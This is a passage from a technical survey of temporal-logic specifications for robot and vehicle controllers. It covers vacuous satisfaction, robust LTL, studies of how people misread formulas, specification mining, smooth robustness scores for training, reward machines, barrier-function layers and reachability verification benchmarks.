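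Other conflicts depend on the physics. "Reach the goal within four seconds" and "never exceed 1 m/s" are compatible as formulas, since nothing in them connects speed with position. They still conflict because the vehicle starts 6 m from the goal region, and detecting the conflict requires a model of the vehicle.

Vacuous satisfaction can also hide a conflict between rules. Suppose one rule requires the vehicle to drive slower than 0.5 m/s whenever the clearance is below 0.3 m, and another requires it to drive faster than 1 m/s in the same situation, to get clear of the obstacle. Trace A satisfies both at any speed because its clearance never drops below 0.3 m, so a simple consistency check passes. Together the rules forbid any clearance below 0.3 m, and no speed satisfies both if a moving obstacle comes that close by itself. A better check looks for a trace that satisfies both rules and also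 ◇[0,6](h < 0.3), and it exposes the conflict because no such trace exists.

### When an assumption fails

Requirements for learned components often have the form "assumption implies guarantee". For example, if the camera's estimate ĥ of the clearance is never off by more than 0.3 m, then the vehicle never enters the unsafe zone:

□[0,7](|ĥ − h| ≤ 0.3) → □[0,7](h ≥ 0).

Suppose that on trace B the estimate is off by 0.31 m at t = 1 but otherwise within the limit. The assumption is then false, which makes the formula true even though the vehicle enters the unsafe zone six seconds later. The formula's robustness is 0.01, and it would be 1.7 if the error at t = 1 were 2 m. A less accurate camera therefore gets a higher score, which makes it dangerous to train the perception module on that score.

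The order of events doesn't affect whether the formula is satisfied either, so a vehicle that crashes at t = 2 satisfies it if its camera fails at t = 6. An engineer can repair this with a past operator by requiring h ≥ 0 at every instant up to which the assumption has held. But after the first breach of the assumption, however small, the repaired formula still requires nothing.

Robust linear temporal logic (rLTL) is a response to this problem. Anevlavis, Neider and colleagues (2019), in *Evrostos*, present a tool for checking it and describe the principle behind it, which is that a small violation of the assumption should cause at most a small violation of the guarantee. The logic replaces true and false with five truth values, written as four bits. For "always p" they are:

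| Truth value | What happens on an infinite trace |
| --- | --- |
| 1111 | p always holds |
| 0111 | p fails for a while but holds forever from some point on |
| 0011 | p keeps failing but also keeps coming back |
| 0001 | p holds at some point, but only finitely often |
| 0000 | p never holds |

In robust LTL, only the value 1111 counts as true, and the others are degrees of false. A robust implication is true if the guarantee's value is at least as high as the assumption's, and otherwise it takes the guarantee's value. If the camera exceeds its error limit in only one frame, the assumption has the value 0111. For the implication to be true, the vehicle must stay out of the unsafe zone from some point on, whereas ordinary LTL would require nothing of it.

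Anevlavis and colleagues demonstrate the difference on a model of air traffic control with three aircraft. A controller called TSAFE takes over an aircraft when a collision is less than three minutes away. The requirement is that if collision alerts for an aircraft eventually stop for good, TSAFE must keep giving back control. They consider a bug that makes TSAFE keep control forever once it has taken over. NuSMV, a standard verification tool, finds the LTL requirement true because the alerts never stop for good in crowded airspace. Their tool returns 0001 for the rLTL version, which indicates that TSAFE gives back control only finitely often.

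With the extra information, the structure that a verification tool has to build for a formula with n subformulas can grow as 5ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ. A simpler class of formulas, which includes more than 60 per cent of those in one public collection, needs at most four ordinary LTL checks, and the growth is 3ⁿ at worst.

rLTL only partly solves the problem for the vehicle. Its truth values reflect how often a requirement fails but not by how much, so errors of 0.31 m and 2 m count the same. The value 0111 also permits a collision, as long as the vehicle stays out of the unsafe zone afterwards. On a seven-second recording, "from some point on" and "keeps coming back" both depend only on the last sample. The logic suits a supervisor that runs indefinitely better than a single manoeuvre.

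### How well people read and write formulas

Two of the researchers behind *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) once attended a talk on robot planning that began with a short introduction to LTL. It contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They went on to survey students and researchers over two years, asking them to translate in both directions between English and LTL. After a first round to find good questions, the error rates were:

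| Participants | Wrong formulas for an English sentence | Wrong English for a formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 57 students of applied logic | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers who knew LTL | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 47% | 24% |

Writing formulas was much harder than reading them. The most common writing mistake was leaving out an "always", as in the recovery requirement above. When reading formulas, half of the 57 students treated "until" as if its second part did not have to come true. Someone with this misconception would think that a vehicle parked outside the unsafe zone satisfies (h ≥ 0) U[0,7] (g ≥ 0).

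*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, collected over 3,000 responses. Students who had taken lectures on finite-trace LTL got 21 to 25 per cent of their formulas wrong. Participants at a specialist symposium on such logics got 34 per cent wrong, though they had no preparation and little time. Beginners learning ordinary LTL got about two thirds wrong.

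These studies used short formulas without real numbers or time intervals. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested STL in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, and their question was closer to one a safety engineer needs to answer. Their 62 participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for one team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it.

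Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing among three answers would give 33 per cent. They tended to approve specifications, so they did well on the valid ones and were usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, which is the worse mistake for safety. Neither indented English text nor decision trees led to significantly better answers than raw formulas, although many participants preferred the text. The 13 people familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

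Hurley and colleagues then tried to improve on this by making people work through examples. Each of their 55 participants judged ten specifications in a similar game, where the player had to reach a target within 30 steps and avoid opponents. One group only gave answers. A second group had to draw three winning paths before calling a specification valid, or one losing path before calling it invalid. A third group did the same, but software rejected any path that broke the specification.

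The three groups were right 62, 66 and 67 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The differences were not statistically significant, and drawing paths roughly doubled the time people took. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a ten-point improvement. In the second group, 34 per cent of the paths didn't meet the specification they were meant to illustrate, so many people had misread it.

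Most participants in both STL studies came from the general public and had only just learned the notation, so the scores don't measure how professional engineers would do. But they undermine the common claim that temporal-logic formulas are easy to understand. Siu and colleagues looked at 25 papers that made such claims, and none had tested them on anyone but the authors.

### Letting software produce the examples

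One participant in the second study imagined that the robot was trying to get caught and checked whether the specification would stop it. Software can do the same search systematically. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people traces that satisfy a formula with very low robustness, since these are often the cases its author overlooked, but they haven't tested this.

An existing tool, STL Debugger, takes a similar approach. Users write a formula, look at its meaning and at generated examples, and revise it when these don't match what they meant. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) reports that the tool was useful when translating dangerous driving scenarios from a safety standard into STL, even for a team with a background in logic. This is encouraging, but it is the team's own experience and not a controlled comparison.

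For the slowing-down rule, a generated example could show a vehicle driving into the unsafe zone and then braking. That would reveal the problem with the interval, which the vacuity and consistency checks both miss. But someone who sees only a few reasonable-looking examples may approve a formula that also allows unreasonable ones.

### Mining formulas from recordings

An algorithm can also derive the formula from recorded traces, which is called specification mining. In parametric STL, an engineer writes a template with unknown constants, and the algorithm finds values that fit the data. For example, trace A satisfies the template □[0,7](h ≥ c) for values of c up to 0.4. For ◇[0,τ](g ≥ 0), the smallest deadline τ that fits is 5 seconds.

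This avoids guessing the constants, and the results can be informative. For example, c = 0.4 is a warning if the engineer expected the vehicle to keep 1 m away. *Survey of Signal Temporal Logic Specification Mining*, by Fan and Kong, mentions an application that finds which throttle inputs keep a car's engine and road speed within limits. Nine of the 14 recent papers it compares don't use templates, so the algorithm must also find the formula's shape. That gives the algorithm more freedom, but the search takes longer and the results tend to be harder to read.

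A mined formula describes what the system did rather than what it should do. On trace B, the same template gives c = −0.2, so the mined "requirement" allows the vehicle to be 0.2 m inside the unsafe zone. Mined constants can also be too strict. A monitor using c = 0.4, mined from trace A, would report a harmless drive with a clearance of 0.39 m as a violation.

Labelling traces as good or bad helps, but different formulas can still fit the same labels. If trace A is good and trace B is bad, both "never enter the unsafe zone" and "be in the goal region at t = 6" separate them, and the data give no reason to prefer the first. Bad examples may also be hard to get, because recording them can put people at risk. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) points out that with only good examples, the shortest formula that fits is "true". One remedy it describes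 is to look for the strictest formula up to a given length, which again risks producing a formula that is too strict.

More data doesn't always solve this. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples*, discuss an algorithm in which two processes take turns using a shared resource. Every run begins with the first process at its first instruction, so a learner may return that as the specification, and no further run will refute it. Their tool, ATLAS, lets the analyst restrict the form of the answer. When they asked for an "always" formula with no other temporal operators that mentions the critical sections as much as possible, ATLAS returned the property the analyst needed, which is that the two processes are never in their critical sections together. However, the analyst already needs a fairly good idea of the answer to ask for it this way.

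### Translating from English

Language models can translate English requirements into formulas. Two such translators are NL2TL (2023), which is included in Fan and Kong's survey and predates today's models, and ReasonSTL (2026), mentioned earlier for its version of until. A translator can prevent notation mistakes, such as forgetting an "always", but it can't recover information missing from the English sentence.

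In their LTL survey, Greenman and colleagues used "Blue will turn on" to mean that the blue light is on now or at some later time, but some participants reasonably wrote formulas that require it to be off now and come on later. A language model's translation can match only one of these readings, and a user who isn't asked which one they meant may never learn that there was a choice. "Avoid the obstacle and reach the goal within seven seconds" is also ambiguous, since it could mean avoiding the obstacle throughout or only until arrival.

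Translating the formula back into English for approval is a weak safeguard, because participants in the study by Siu and colleagues judged English versions no more accurately than formulas. A better check is to run the formula on a few traces that the engineer has already decided should pass or fail. If trace A should pass and trace B should fail, this check exposes the error in "safe until arrival", which accepts both.

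Such tests should use the same software that will later check the real system, because tools differ in their definitions of until.

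## Training a controller from a formula

Running a controller network with weights θ in a simulator produces a trace, and the trace has a robustness ρ. Training can therefore adjust θ to raise ρ. If the simulator is differentiable, so that software can compute how each state x_t depends on the weights, the chain rule gives

dρ/dθ = Σ_t (∂ρ/∂x_t)(dx_t/dθ),

and gradient ascent repeatedly moves θ a small step in that direction. Reinforcement learning needs no derivatives of the simulator. It tries out commands, collects a reward and makes the commands that led to high rewards more likely.

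Both methods have trouble with robustness as the logic defines it. Its minima and maxima pass the gradient to a single instant of the trace. Its value also depends on the whole trace, whereas standard reinforcement learning assumes a reward at each step that depends only on the current state and command.

### One sample receives the whole gradient

On trace A, "safe throughout" has robustness 0.4, which is the clearance at t = 3. The derivative of the robustness is 1 with respect to that clearance and 0 with respect to the other seven clearances and all the goal margins. A gradient step therefore gives no information about the commands after t = 3. Once the clearance at t = 3 rises above 0.6 m, the clearance at t = 2 becomes the minimum and the only one with a nonzero derivative, so training corrects one sample at a time.

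The usual remedy is a smooth minimum. For values h₁ to hₙ and a sharpness k, it is

s = −(1/k) ln(e^(−k·h₁) + … + e^(−k·hₙ)).

Let m be the true minimum. The sum contains the term e^(−km), and no other term is larger, so the sum lies between e^(−km) and n·e^(−km). Taking logarithms gives the error bound

m − (ln n)/k ≤ s ≤ m.

The derivative of s with respect to each hᵢ is that sample's share of the sum. On trace A, the shares are:

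| t (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h (m) | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Share for k = 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Share for k = 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A small k spreads the gradient widely but distorts the value. The smooth minimum is 0.39 for k = 10 and −0.71 for k = 1, so with k = 1 a satisfied formula looks violated. The bound guarantees the right sign on this trace if k is above (ln 8)/0.4, or about 5.2. For the same seven seconds sampled a hundred times per second, that threshold would rise to about 16.

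The matching smooth maximum, (1/k) ln(e^(k·g₁) + … + e^(k·gₙ)), overestimates the true maximum by at most (ln n)/k. On trace A, ◇[0,4](g ≥ 0) has robustness −0.5, but the smooth value is −0.18 for k = 1 and +0.89 for k = 0.5. The positive value wrongly indicates that the trace met the deadline comfortably. Overestimating is more dangerous than underestimating, because training may stop improving the controller on a requirement it still violates. The smooth value of a formula with both "always" and "eventually" can be too high or too low, so it's sensible to train on the smooth value but judge the finished traces by the exact one.

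### Averaged scores

Another approach is to average the clearances over the samples. The plain average is 1.75 m on trace A, but it is still positive, at 1.2 m, on trace B, which ends inside the unsafe zone, because a few seconds in open space outweigh the violation.

Arithmetic-geometric mean robustness, whose authors used the earlier example of a robot with a nearly inadequate battery, avoids this by treating satisfied and violated formulas differently. It first scales all values to lie between −1 and 1. For "and" and "always" over scaled values η₁ to ηₙ, the score is

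((1 + η₁) · … · (1 + ηₙ))^(1/n) − 1 if all the values are positive,

and otherwise the sum of the negative values divided by n. "Or" and "eventually" use the mirror image, so a longer stay in the goal region raises the score.

Liu and colleagues train with a different average, called exponential robustness. If the minimum m of the values ρᵢ is positive, they replace each ρᵢ with m(2 − e^((m − ρᵢ)/m)), which lies between m and 2m. If m is negative, they use m·e^((ρᵢ − m)/m), which lies between m and 0. The score is a weighted mean of m and the average of these replacements, so large values of ρᵢ can raise it a little but never change its sign.

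For □[0,7](h ≥ 0), the scores compare as follows, with clearances divided by 4 m for the arithmetic-geometric mean and equal weights for the exponential score:

| Score | Trace A | Trace B | What the sign proves | Samples that receive gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum | 0.4 | −0.2 | satisfaction or violation | the lowest |
| Smooth minimum, k = 10 | 0.39 | −0.20 | satisfaction, if positive | all, mainly the lowest |
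| Smooth minimum, k = 1 | −0.71 | −1.26 | satisfaction, if positive | all |
| Plain average | 1.75 | 1.20 | violation, if negative | all equally |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 0.42 | −0.006 | satisfaction or violation | all if satisfied, otherwise only the violating ones |
| Exponential | 0.55 | −0.11 | satisfaction or violation | all, mainly the lowest |

Only the minimum and a positive smooth minimum can safely be read as margins. For example, the exponential score on trace A is 0.55, which is larger than the true margin of 0.4 m.

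No score for "φ and ψ" has all three of the properties one might want. *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) discusses this conflict, which Varnai and Dimarogonas noticed in 2020. If the parts score a and b, a∗b is the score of the whole. Ideally, brackets shouldn't matter ((a∗b)∗c = a∗(b∗c)), repeating a requirement shouldn't change the score (a∗a = a), and when both parts score equally, improving either one should raise the total, a property called shadow-lifting.

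These properties are incompatible for a differentiable score. Associativity and idempotence give a∗(a∗b) = (a∗a)∗b = a∗b. Let p be the slope of a∗b with respect to b at a point where both parts equal c. Differentiating a∗(a∗b) = a∗b with respect to b at that point gives p² = p, so p is 0 or 1, and shadow-lifting rules out 0. The slope with respect to a must be 1 for the same reason. But differentiating c∗c = c shows that the two slopes must add up to 1, not 2.

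The minimum lacks shadow-lifting. The smooth minimum breaks the rule about repetition, so writing h ≥ 0 twice lowers the score by (ln 2)/k, or 0.69 m for k = 1. The result of repeated averaging depends on how the terms are grouped: averaging 1 with 3 and the result with 5 gives 3.5, while averaging 3 with 5 first gives 2.5. It isn't clear how much these failures matter in practice. Chevallier and colleagues cite a comparison by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, who concluded that the steepness of the score mattered more for learning than properties such as shadow-lifting.

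### What machine-checked proofs cover

Differentiable versions of a logic are easy to program incorrectly, and the only sign of a mistake may be poor training. Chevallier and colleagues found that in earlier work on training with LTL, the published mathematics and the code differed, partly because the definitions did not handle the end of a finite trace. They wrote their own semantics for finite-trace LTL in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Their definitions work on tensors, the multi-dimensional arrays used in deep learning, so one calculation can cover a batch of traces.

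They proved that their loss function agrees with the logic's true-or-false rules and that their formula for its derivative is correct. Isabelle then generated the code, which they connected to PyTorch, a standard deep-learning library. In their experiments, a neural network learned to plan paths that satisfy given formulas.

A user who expects a different operator can misread what a correct proof guarantees. U here is the weak until described earlier, so a vehicle that stays parked outside the unsafe zone satisfies "safe until arrival" without ever arriving. An engineer who wants the vehicle to arrive has to add a separate "eventually".

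*GradSTL*, by the same group, extends the method to full STL, including nested operators, until and irregular sampling. It uses the smooth minimum and maximum with γ = 1/k. The first of its two main theorems is that the computed derivative is correct for every γ > 0. The second is that the formula is true if the robustness approaches a positive number as γ shrinks to 0, and false if it approaches a negative number. The second theorem concerns only the limit, so it does not rule out the value of −0.71 that k = 1 gives on trace A.

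*GradSTL* also represents whether a sample lies in the time window as a number. For "always", it takes the larger of the sample's robustness and x, the time in seconds until the window opens, which is negative once the window is open. With the window [0,7], x is 0 at the first sample, so a vehicle that starts 0.5 m inside the unsafe zone scores 0 there instead of −0.5, even without smoothing. One second later, x is −1, so no violation can score below −1. The theorem still holds because a score of zero indicates neither satisfaction nor violation, but the score mixes seconds with metres.

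In the main test, a simulated medical robot had 50 seconds to fetch medicine from a cabinet, give it to a patient in bed and return to its dock. It had to spend five seconds at each stop, obey a speed limit and avoid the desk, the chair and the bed. The optimiser started with a path of straight lines that ran through furniture. It adjusted 50 irregularly spaced points on the path over 500 steps, and the final path satisfied the formula. This shows that the gradients are useful, but the optimiser adjusted a single path, not a controller that could respond to a different start.

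The formula's horizon is also 200 seconds because its "eventually" operators are nested, but the path lasts only 50 seconds. The final sample alone can therefore satisfy the formula's last part, "return to the dock and stay for 50 seconds".

### Giving the learner a memory

Suppose the vehicle has to inspect the obstacle and then drive to the goal. Halfway between the two, it should head for the obstacle if the inspection isn't done yet and for the goal if it is. A policy, the rule a learner uses to choose commands, can't do both if its only input is the vehicle's position.

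One solution is to also give the policy its recent observations. For a requirement that spans 500 steps, the policy may need 500 past observations, most of them irrelevant. Storing only the formula's progress takes less memory. For the inspection task without deadlines, one bit is enough. The recovery requirement, under which a clearance below 0.7 m must be followed by one of at least 1.5 m within two seconds, needs clocks. On trace A, one clock starts at t = 2 and another at t = 3, and the first expires before the clearance recovers. A policy that receives the clocks as input can learn to act faster when little time is left.

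*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) automates this bookkeeping by translating the formula into an automaton (a finite-state machine) with a clock. When the formula imposes two requirements at once, the automaton splits into copies that must all succeed. A reward machine built from this automaton stores each copy's state and clock, passes them to the policy, and gives a reward whenever copies are in accepting states.

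The machine also gives more reward for satisfying a predicate by a wider margin, because it treats each predicate's value as if it contained random noise. In one worked example, a target region extends from 3 to 5, and whenever the system leaves it, it must return within one time unit. At position 3.1, just inside the edge, the machine counts the system as inside with probability 0.6. The other 0.4 counts as a departure and is split equally between two obligations, to watch for later departures and to return in time. The 0.2 for watching joins the 0.6 in an accepting state, and the 0.2 for returning goes to a new copy whose clock starts at zero. The accepting state therefore holds 0.8, and the reward is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 instead of the full 0.1.

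Their test task required a single position signal x to rise above 3 and then fall below −3, while staying between −6 and 6. A harder version also required x to return to the region between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of visiting either target. The printed predicates for this central region have their signs reversed, which would require x to be both at least 2 and at most −2. They used five simulated environments, ranging from a pole balanced on a cart to a robotic hand.

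The baselines received robustness as a reward at each step. Some took the last 5, 50 or 500 signal values as input, and another used a recurrent network, which learns what to retain from earlier inputs. All methods trained for 400,000 steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

On the easier task, the reward machine quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1. It beat the baselines everywhere except on Fetch, a robot arm, where they were competitive. On the harder task, the baselines did much worse, while the reward machine stayed at or near the best possible rate. A version without the simulated noise satisfied the formula about as often but usually with smaller margins.

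Bozkurt and colleagues smoothed the learning curves behind these results by taking the maximum over nearby evaluations before averaging, so every method looks somewhat better and steadier than it was.

They also prove that a policy with the maximum possible return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. But the proof requires the full reward at every step, and a system that must first travel to a target earns less until it arrives. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the policies in the experiments, which also used PPO's default discounting instead of the theory's scheme. The machine's memory was also limited to 50 entries, and it treats any further obligation as a failure.

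### Splitting a formula into timed subgoals

An "eventually" leaves open when something must happen, so a learner can't tell whether it should be working on that part now. Meng, Chen and Fan (2025), in *TGPO*, remove this freedom by choosing the times first. Take the earlier requirement to inspect the obstacle and then reach the goal:

◇[0,4](h ≤ 0.5 ∧ ◇[0,3](g ≥ 0)).

Temporal grounded policy optimization picks a time τ₁ between 0 and 4 for the inspection and a delay τ₂ between 0 and 3 for the drive to the goal. With τ₁ = 3 and τ₂ = 2, the task becomes satisfying h ≤ 0.5 at t = 3 and g ≥ 0 at t = 5. Trace A meets both conditions.

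The policy receives these times, the current time, the number of completed subgoals and a record of any broken constraints. At each step, it receives a reward based on its distance to the current subgoal. It also receives bonuses for completing a subgoal or the whole task, a penalty for breaking a constraint, and the formula's robustness as a reward at the end.

Some schedules are impossible, such as one that requires the vehicle to cross the map in a second. PPO already trains a critic, a second network that predicts future reward, and TGPO uses it to find promising schedules. Using only the schedules the critic rated highest reduced success from about 80 to 54 per cent in one test, probably because an untrained critic predicts reward poorly. The full method therefore also uses random schedules and ones that have worked before.

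Meng and colleagues tested ten formulas in each of five environments. With guided schedules, TGPO succeeded in 87.53 per cent of cases for a point moving in the plane, compared with 84.11 per cent for a baseline that stores past states. The gap was much larger for a quadrotor drone and a four-legged robot, where TGPO succeeded in 86.46 and 61.57 per cent of cases respectively and most baselines stayed below 10 per cent. If anything, the comparison favoured the baselines, which had ten attempts per start and kept the one with the highest robustness, while TGPO had one.

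An experiment on the moving point shows which parts of the reward mattered:

| Reward, with the memory described above | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Robustness at the end only | 11.73% |
| Robustness and constraint penalty | 46.85% |
| Robustness, penalty and distance to the subgoal | 84.59% |
| All rewards | 88.99% |

Using robustness as the only reward trained the controller poorly, even with a suitable memory. Success also depended on the memory. With the rewards in the third row, removing the progress record cut the success rate to 47.51 per cent, and removing the current time as well cut it to 11.43 per cent.

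TGPO doesn't handle formulas that contain "or". It also doesn't handle formulas that put an "eventually" inside an "always", such as "keep coming back", because they would need a separate time variable for every instant. Meng and colleagues tested formulas with up to five time variables, and they don't guarantee that training finds the best policy.

### A last layer that enforces the formula

A reward encourages a network to satisfy a formula. Liu and colleagues instead add a final layer, BarrierNet, that changes the network's commands when they would lead to a violation. The layer uses barrier functions. A barrier function b must start positive, and the layer permits only commands for which

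db/dt ≥ −p·b,

where p is a positive number. As b approaches zero, it may fall only more and more slowly, so it never becomes negative. For the unsafe zone, b can simply be the clearance h. With p = 1 and 0.4 m of clearance, the vehicle may approach the obstacle at no more than 0.4 m/s.

Reaching the goal needs a barrier that changes over time, since g starts at −6. One choice is b = g + 7 − t, which is 1 at the start and equals g at t = 7. Keeping b at or above zero confines the vehicle to a disc that shrinks to the goal region by the deadline. At each step, the layer solves a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem, to find the command closest to the network's output among those that meet all the constraints. Gradients can pass through this calculation, so training can also adjust p and how fast the disc shrinks.

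In a simulation, a robot had to visit one region within two seconds and another between two and five seconds, while avoiding two obstacles. With a BarrierNet layer, the network's average robustness was positive from the first training step. Without the layer, the same network needed about 150 steps to reach a positive average, and its final average was lower.

The method accepts only conjunctions of "always" and "eventually" formulas, without nesting. It also needs a known model of the system, and any region the system must eventually reach has to be circular.

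A more serious problem is that the constraints can conflict. Suppose the vehicle is directly behind the obstacle with 0.4 m of clearance, and the edge of the shrinking disc has just reached the vehicle, so b = 0 for the goal. The goal constraint requires the vehicle to approach the goal at 1 m/s or faster, but the obstacle lies in that direction and the safety constraint allows at most 0.4 m/s. No command satisfies both, so the quadratic program has no solution. The 2023 experiment put no limit on the robot's acceleration, which makes such conflicts less likely.

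Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet*. They add to the formula the limits on the commands and the conditions for the program to be solvable, and train on the robustness of the whole formula. The task still cannot contain "until", "or" or nested operators, although one of the solvability conditions is an until formula. Barrier parameters can now change during a run, and regions can have other smooth convex shapes, such as ellipses.

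Under the new theorem, the system satisfies the formula if the program remains solvable throughout. Training makes the program more likely to remain solvable but does not ensure it. Both versions also compute commands at discrete steps, so their continuous-time guarantees do not fully cover the time between steps.

### Good averages and unintended solutions

Training usually maximises an average over sampled runs, and a policy can have a high average even if it fails in some of them. A policy that satisfies the formula with robustness 0.1 in every run averages 0.1. Another that achieves 1.0 in 60 per cent of runs and −0.5 in the rest averages 0.4, although it violates the formula in 40 per cent of runs. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore maximise the probability of satisfaction and use average robustness only for evaluation.

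Liu and colleagues point out that a policy that satisfies the formula in every training run may still fail from a starting state it has never seen. More samples make such failures less likely in the sampled region, but a claim about every starting state needs a separate proof.

A policy can also satisfy the formula without doing what the formula's author wanted. In a mild example from the 2023 BarrierNet experiment, an untrained barrier controller drove the robot only to the edge of the second region, and the robot left once the layer had dropped the completed requirement. This satisfied the formula, which required the robot to visit the region but not to stay there. After training for robustness, the robot reached the region's centre.

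Rewards for partial progress can introduce loopholes that the formula doesn't have. When a task includes staying in a region, the progress record in *TGPO* checks only the first and last instants of the stay. If the vehicle's goal margins at t = 5, 6 and 7 were 0.3, −0.5 and 0.7, it would earn the bonus for a two-second stay despite being outside the region at t = 6. The distance reward and the final robustness reward discourage this but don't rule it out.

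Rules with an "if" part are another source of unintended solutions. The earlier rule requires the vehicle to slow to under 0.5 m/s within a second whenever its clearance is below 0.3 m. If the vehicle passes the obstacle at 2 m/s with 0.4 m of clearance, the implication's robustness is the larger of 0.1, from the clearance, and −1.5, from the speed. The gradient therefore depends only on the clearance, so the vehicle learns to keep its distance but doesn't learn to brake. The policy can then satisfy the rule throughout training without having learned how to respond when a moving obstacle comes within 0.3 m.

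## Checking a formula over all behaviours: verification and falsification

Training leaves open whether a controller satisfies its formula from every starting state. Verification aims to settle this by proving that

ρ(φ, s₀) > 0 for every starting state s₀ in I,

where I is the set of allowed starting states and ρ(φ, s₀) is the robustness of the trace that begins at s₀. If wind or sensor noise can disturb the vehicle, the claim must also cover every allowed disturbance. Falsification works from the other side, by searching for a single trace with negative robustness.

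No algorithm can decide, for every system and every formula, whether all of the system's behaviours satisfy the formula. A network of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, can simulate any computer program if it repeatedly processes its own output. An algorithm that could always decide whether a closed loop eventually reaches a given set could therefore decide whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

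A time limit removes this obstacle but leaves a practical one. If a ReLU controller is paired with a plant (the physical system it controls) that has linear dynamics, the closed loop's behaviour over seven steps divides into finitely many linear cases, which a computer could in principle check one by one. But each unit is either on or off at each step, so ten units allow up to 2⁷⁰ combinations, or about 10²¹. If the physics involves sines or air drag, computing the exact set of possible states is usually infeasible. Most tools therefore compute a set that is somewhat too large.

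### Reachable sets

Let R_t be the reachable set at time t, which contains every state the closed loop can be in at that time. For the running example:

- □[0,7](h ≥ 0) holds on every trace exactly when no R_t from t = 0 to t = 7 contains a state in the unsafe zone.
- ◇[0,7](g ≥ 0) holds on every trace if, at some time t up to 7, the whole of R_t lies in the goal region.

The condition for "eventually" is sufficient but not necessary, because it requires one time that works for every trace, while the formula allows a different time for each. Trace B is in the goal region at t = 5 and has left by t = 6. Suppose another vehicle drives the same path one second later and is in the goal region at t = 6 but not at t = 5. Both traces satisfy the formula, but the vehicles are never in the goal region at the same time.

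For a fixed controller, safety and arrival can have separate proofs. Every trace satisfies □[0,7](h ≥ 0) ∧ ◇[0,7](g ≥ 0) exactly when every trace satisfies the first part and every trace satisfies the second. (As explained earlier, the same does not hold for what the best possible controller could achieve.)

Separate proofs don't work for "or", because some traces may satisfy one alternative and the rest the other. The recovery requirement, under which a clearance below 0.7 m must be followed by one of at least 1.5 m within two seconds, is also difficult to check, because a plain list of reachable sets doesn't link each state to its past. If R₂ contains some states that are too close and R₄ contains some that are far enough away, the two sets don't show whether the vehicles that were too close are the ones that recovered.

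### Why the answer may be "unknown"

Suppose a tool computes a larger set that contains R_t. If the larger set doesn't overlap the unsafe zone, neither does R_t, and the proof is valid. If it does overlap, the answer is "unknown", because the system may never be able to reach the unsafe states in the set. Similarly, if the larger set fits inside the goal, so does R_t, and if it doesn't fit, the answer is "unknown".

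The sets can grow quickly even for a one-line system. Suppose x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.5u_t, the controller is u_t = −x_t, and x starts anywhere between −1 and 1. Each step halves x, so after seven steps x is within 0.008 of zero. A tool that stores only the ranges of x and u, not the connection between them, must include the case where x = 1 and u = 1. It computes a range from −1.5 to 1.5 after one step and from about −17 to 17 after seven.

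Tools can reduce this overestimation in two main ways. They can express the state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small error interval, which preserves most of the connection between x and u, or they can split the starting set and analyse each part separately. In the example, splitting the starting set at zero reduces the first step's range from ±1.5 to ±1. However, the number of parts grows rapidly with the number of state variables.

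### What current tools can prove

In the 2026 round of the ARCH-COMP competition, four tools ran on the same hardware. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the results, of which these are a selection (a dash means that the tool reported no result):

| Requirement | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control: keep a safe distance for 5 s | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s | proved, 0.1 s |
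| Unicycle: reach the goal set within 10 s | proved, 8.0 s | proved, 10.5 s | proved, 7.1 s | – |
| Navigation, standard controller: reach-avoid, 6 s | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved | – |
| Navigation, robust controller: reach-avoid, 6 s | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s | proved, 33 s |
| Quadrotor: settle at an altitude, 5 s | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unknown | – |
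| Spacecraft docking: obey a speed limit for 40 s | unknown | – | unknown | – |
| Single pendulum: keep the angle in range from 0.5 to 1 s | proved, 4.1 s | proved, 0.6 s | proved, 4.1 s | violated |
| Airplane: keep position and angles in range for 2 s | violated | violated | violated | – |

The unicycle row is an example of proving arrival at a common time. In simulations the vehicle reaches its goal set only at the last moment. JuliaReach therefore split the starting set into 21 boxes and evaluated the reachable set at exactly t = 10, when it fits inside the goal.

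The two navigation controllers have the same task and the same size, but the robust one was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the standard one, and CROWN-Reach needed 25 boxes for it instead of 640. The training method can therefore determine whether a controller can be proved safe, even if both versions behave well in simulation.

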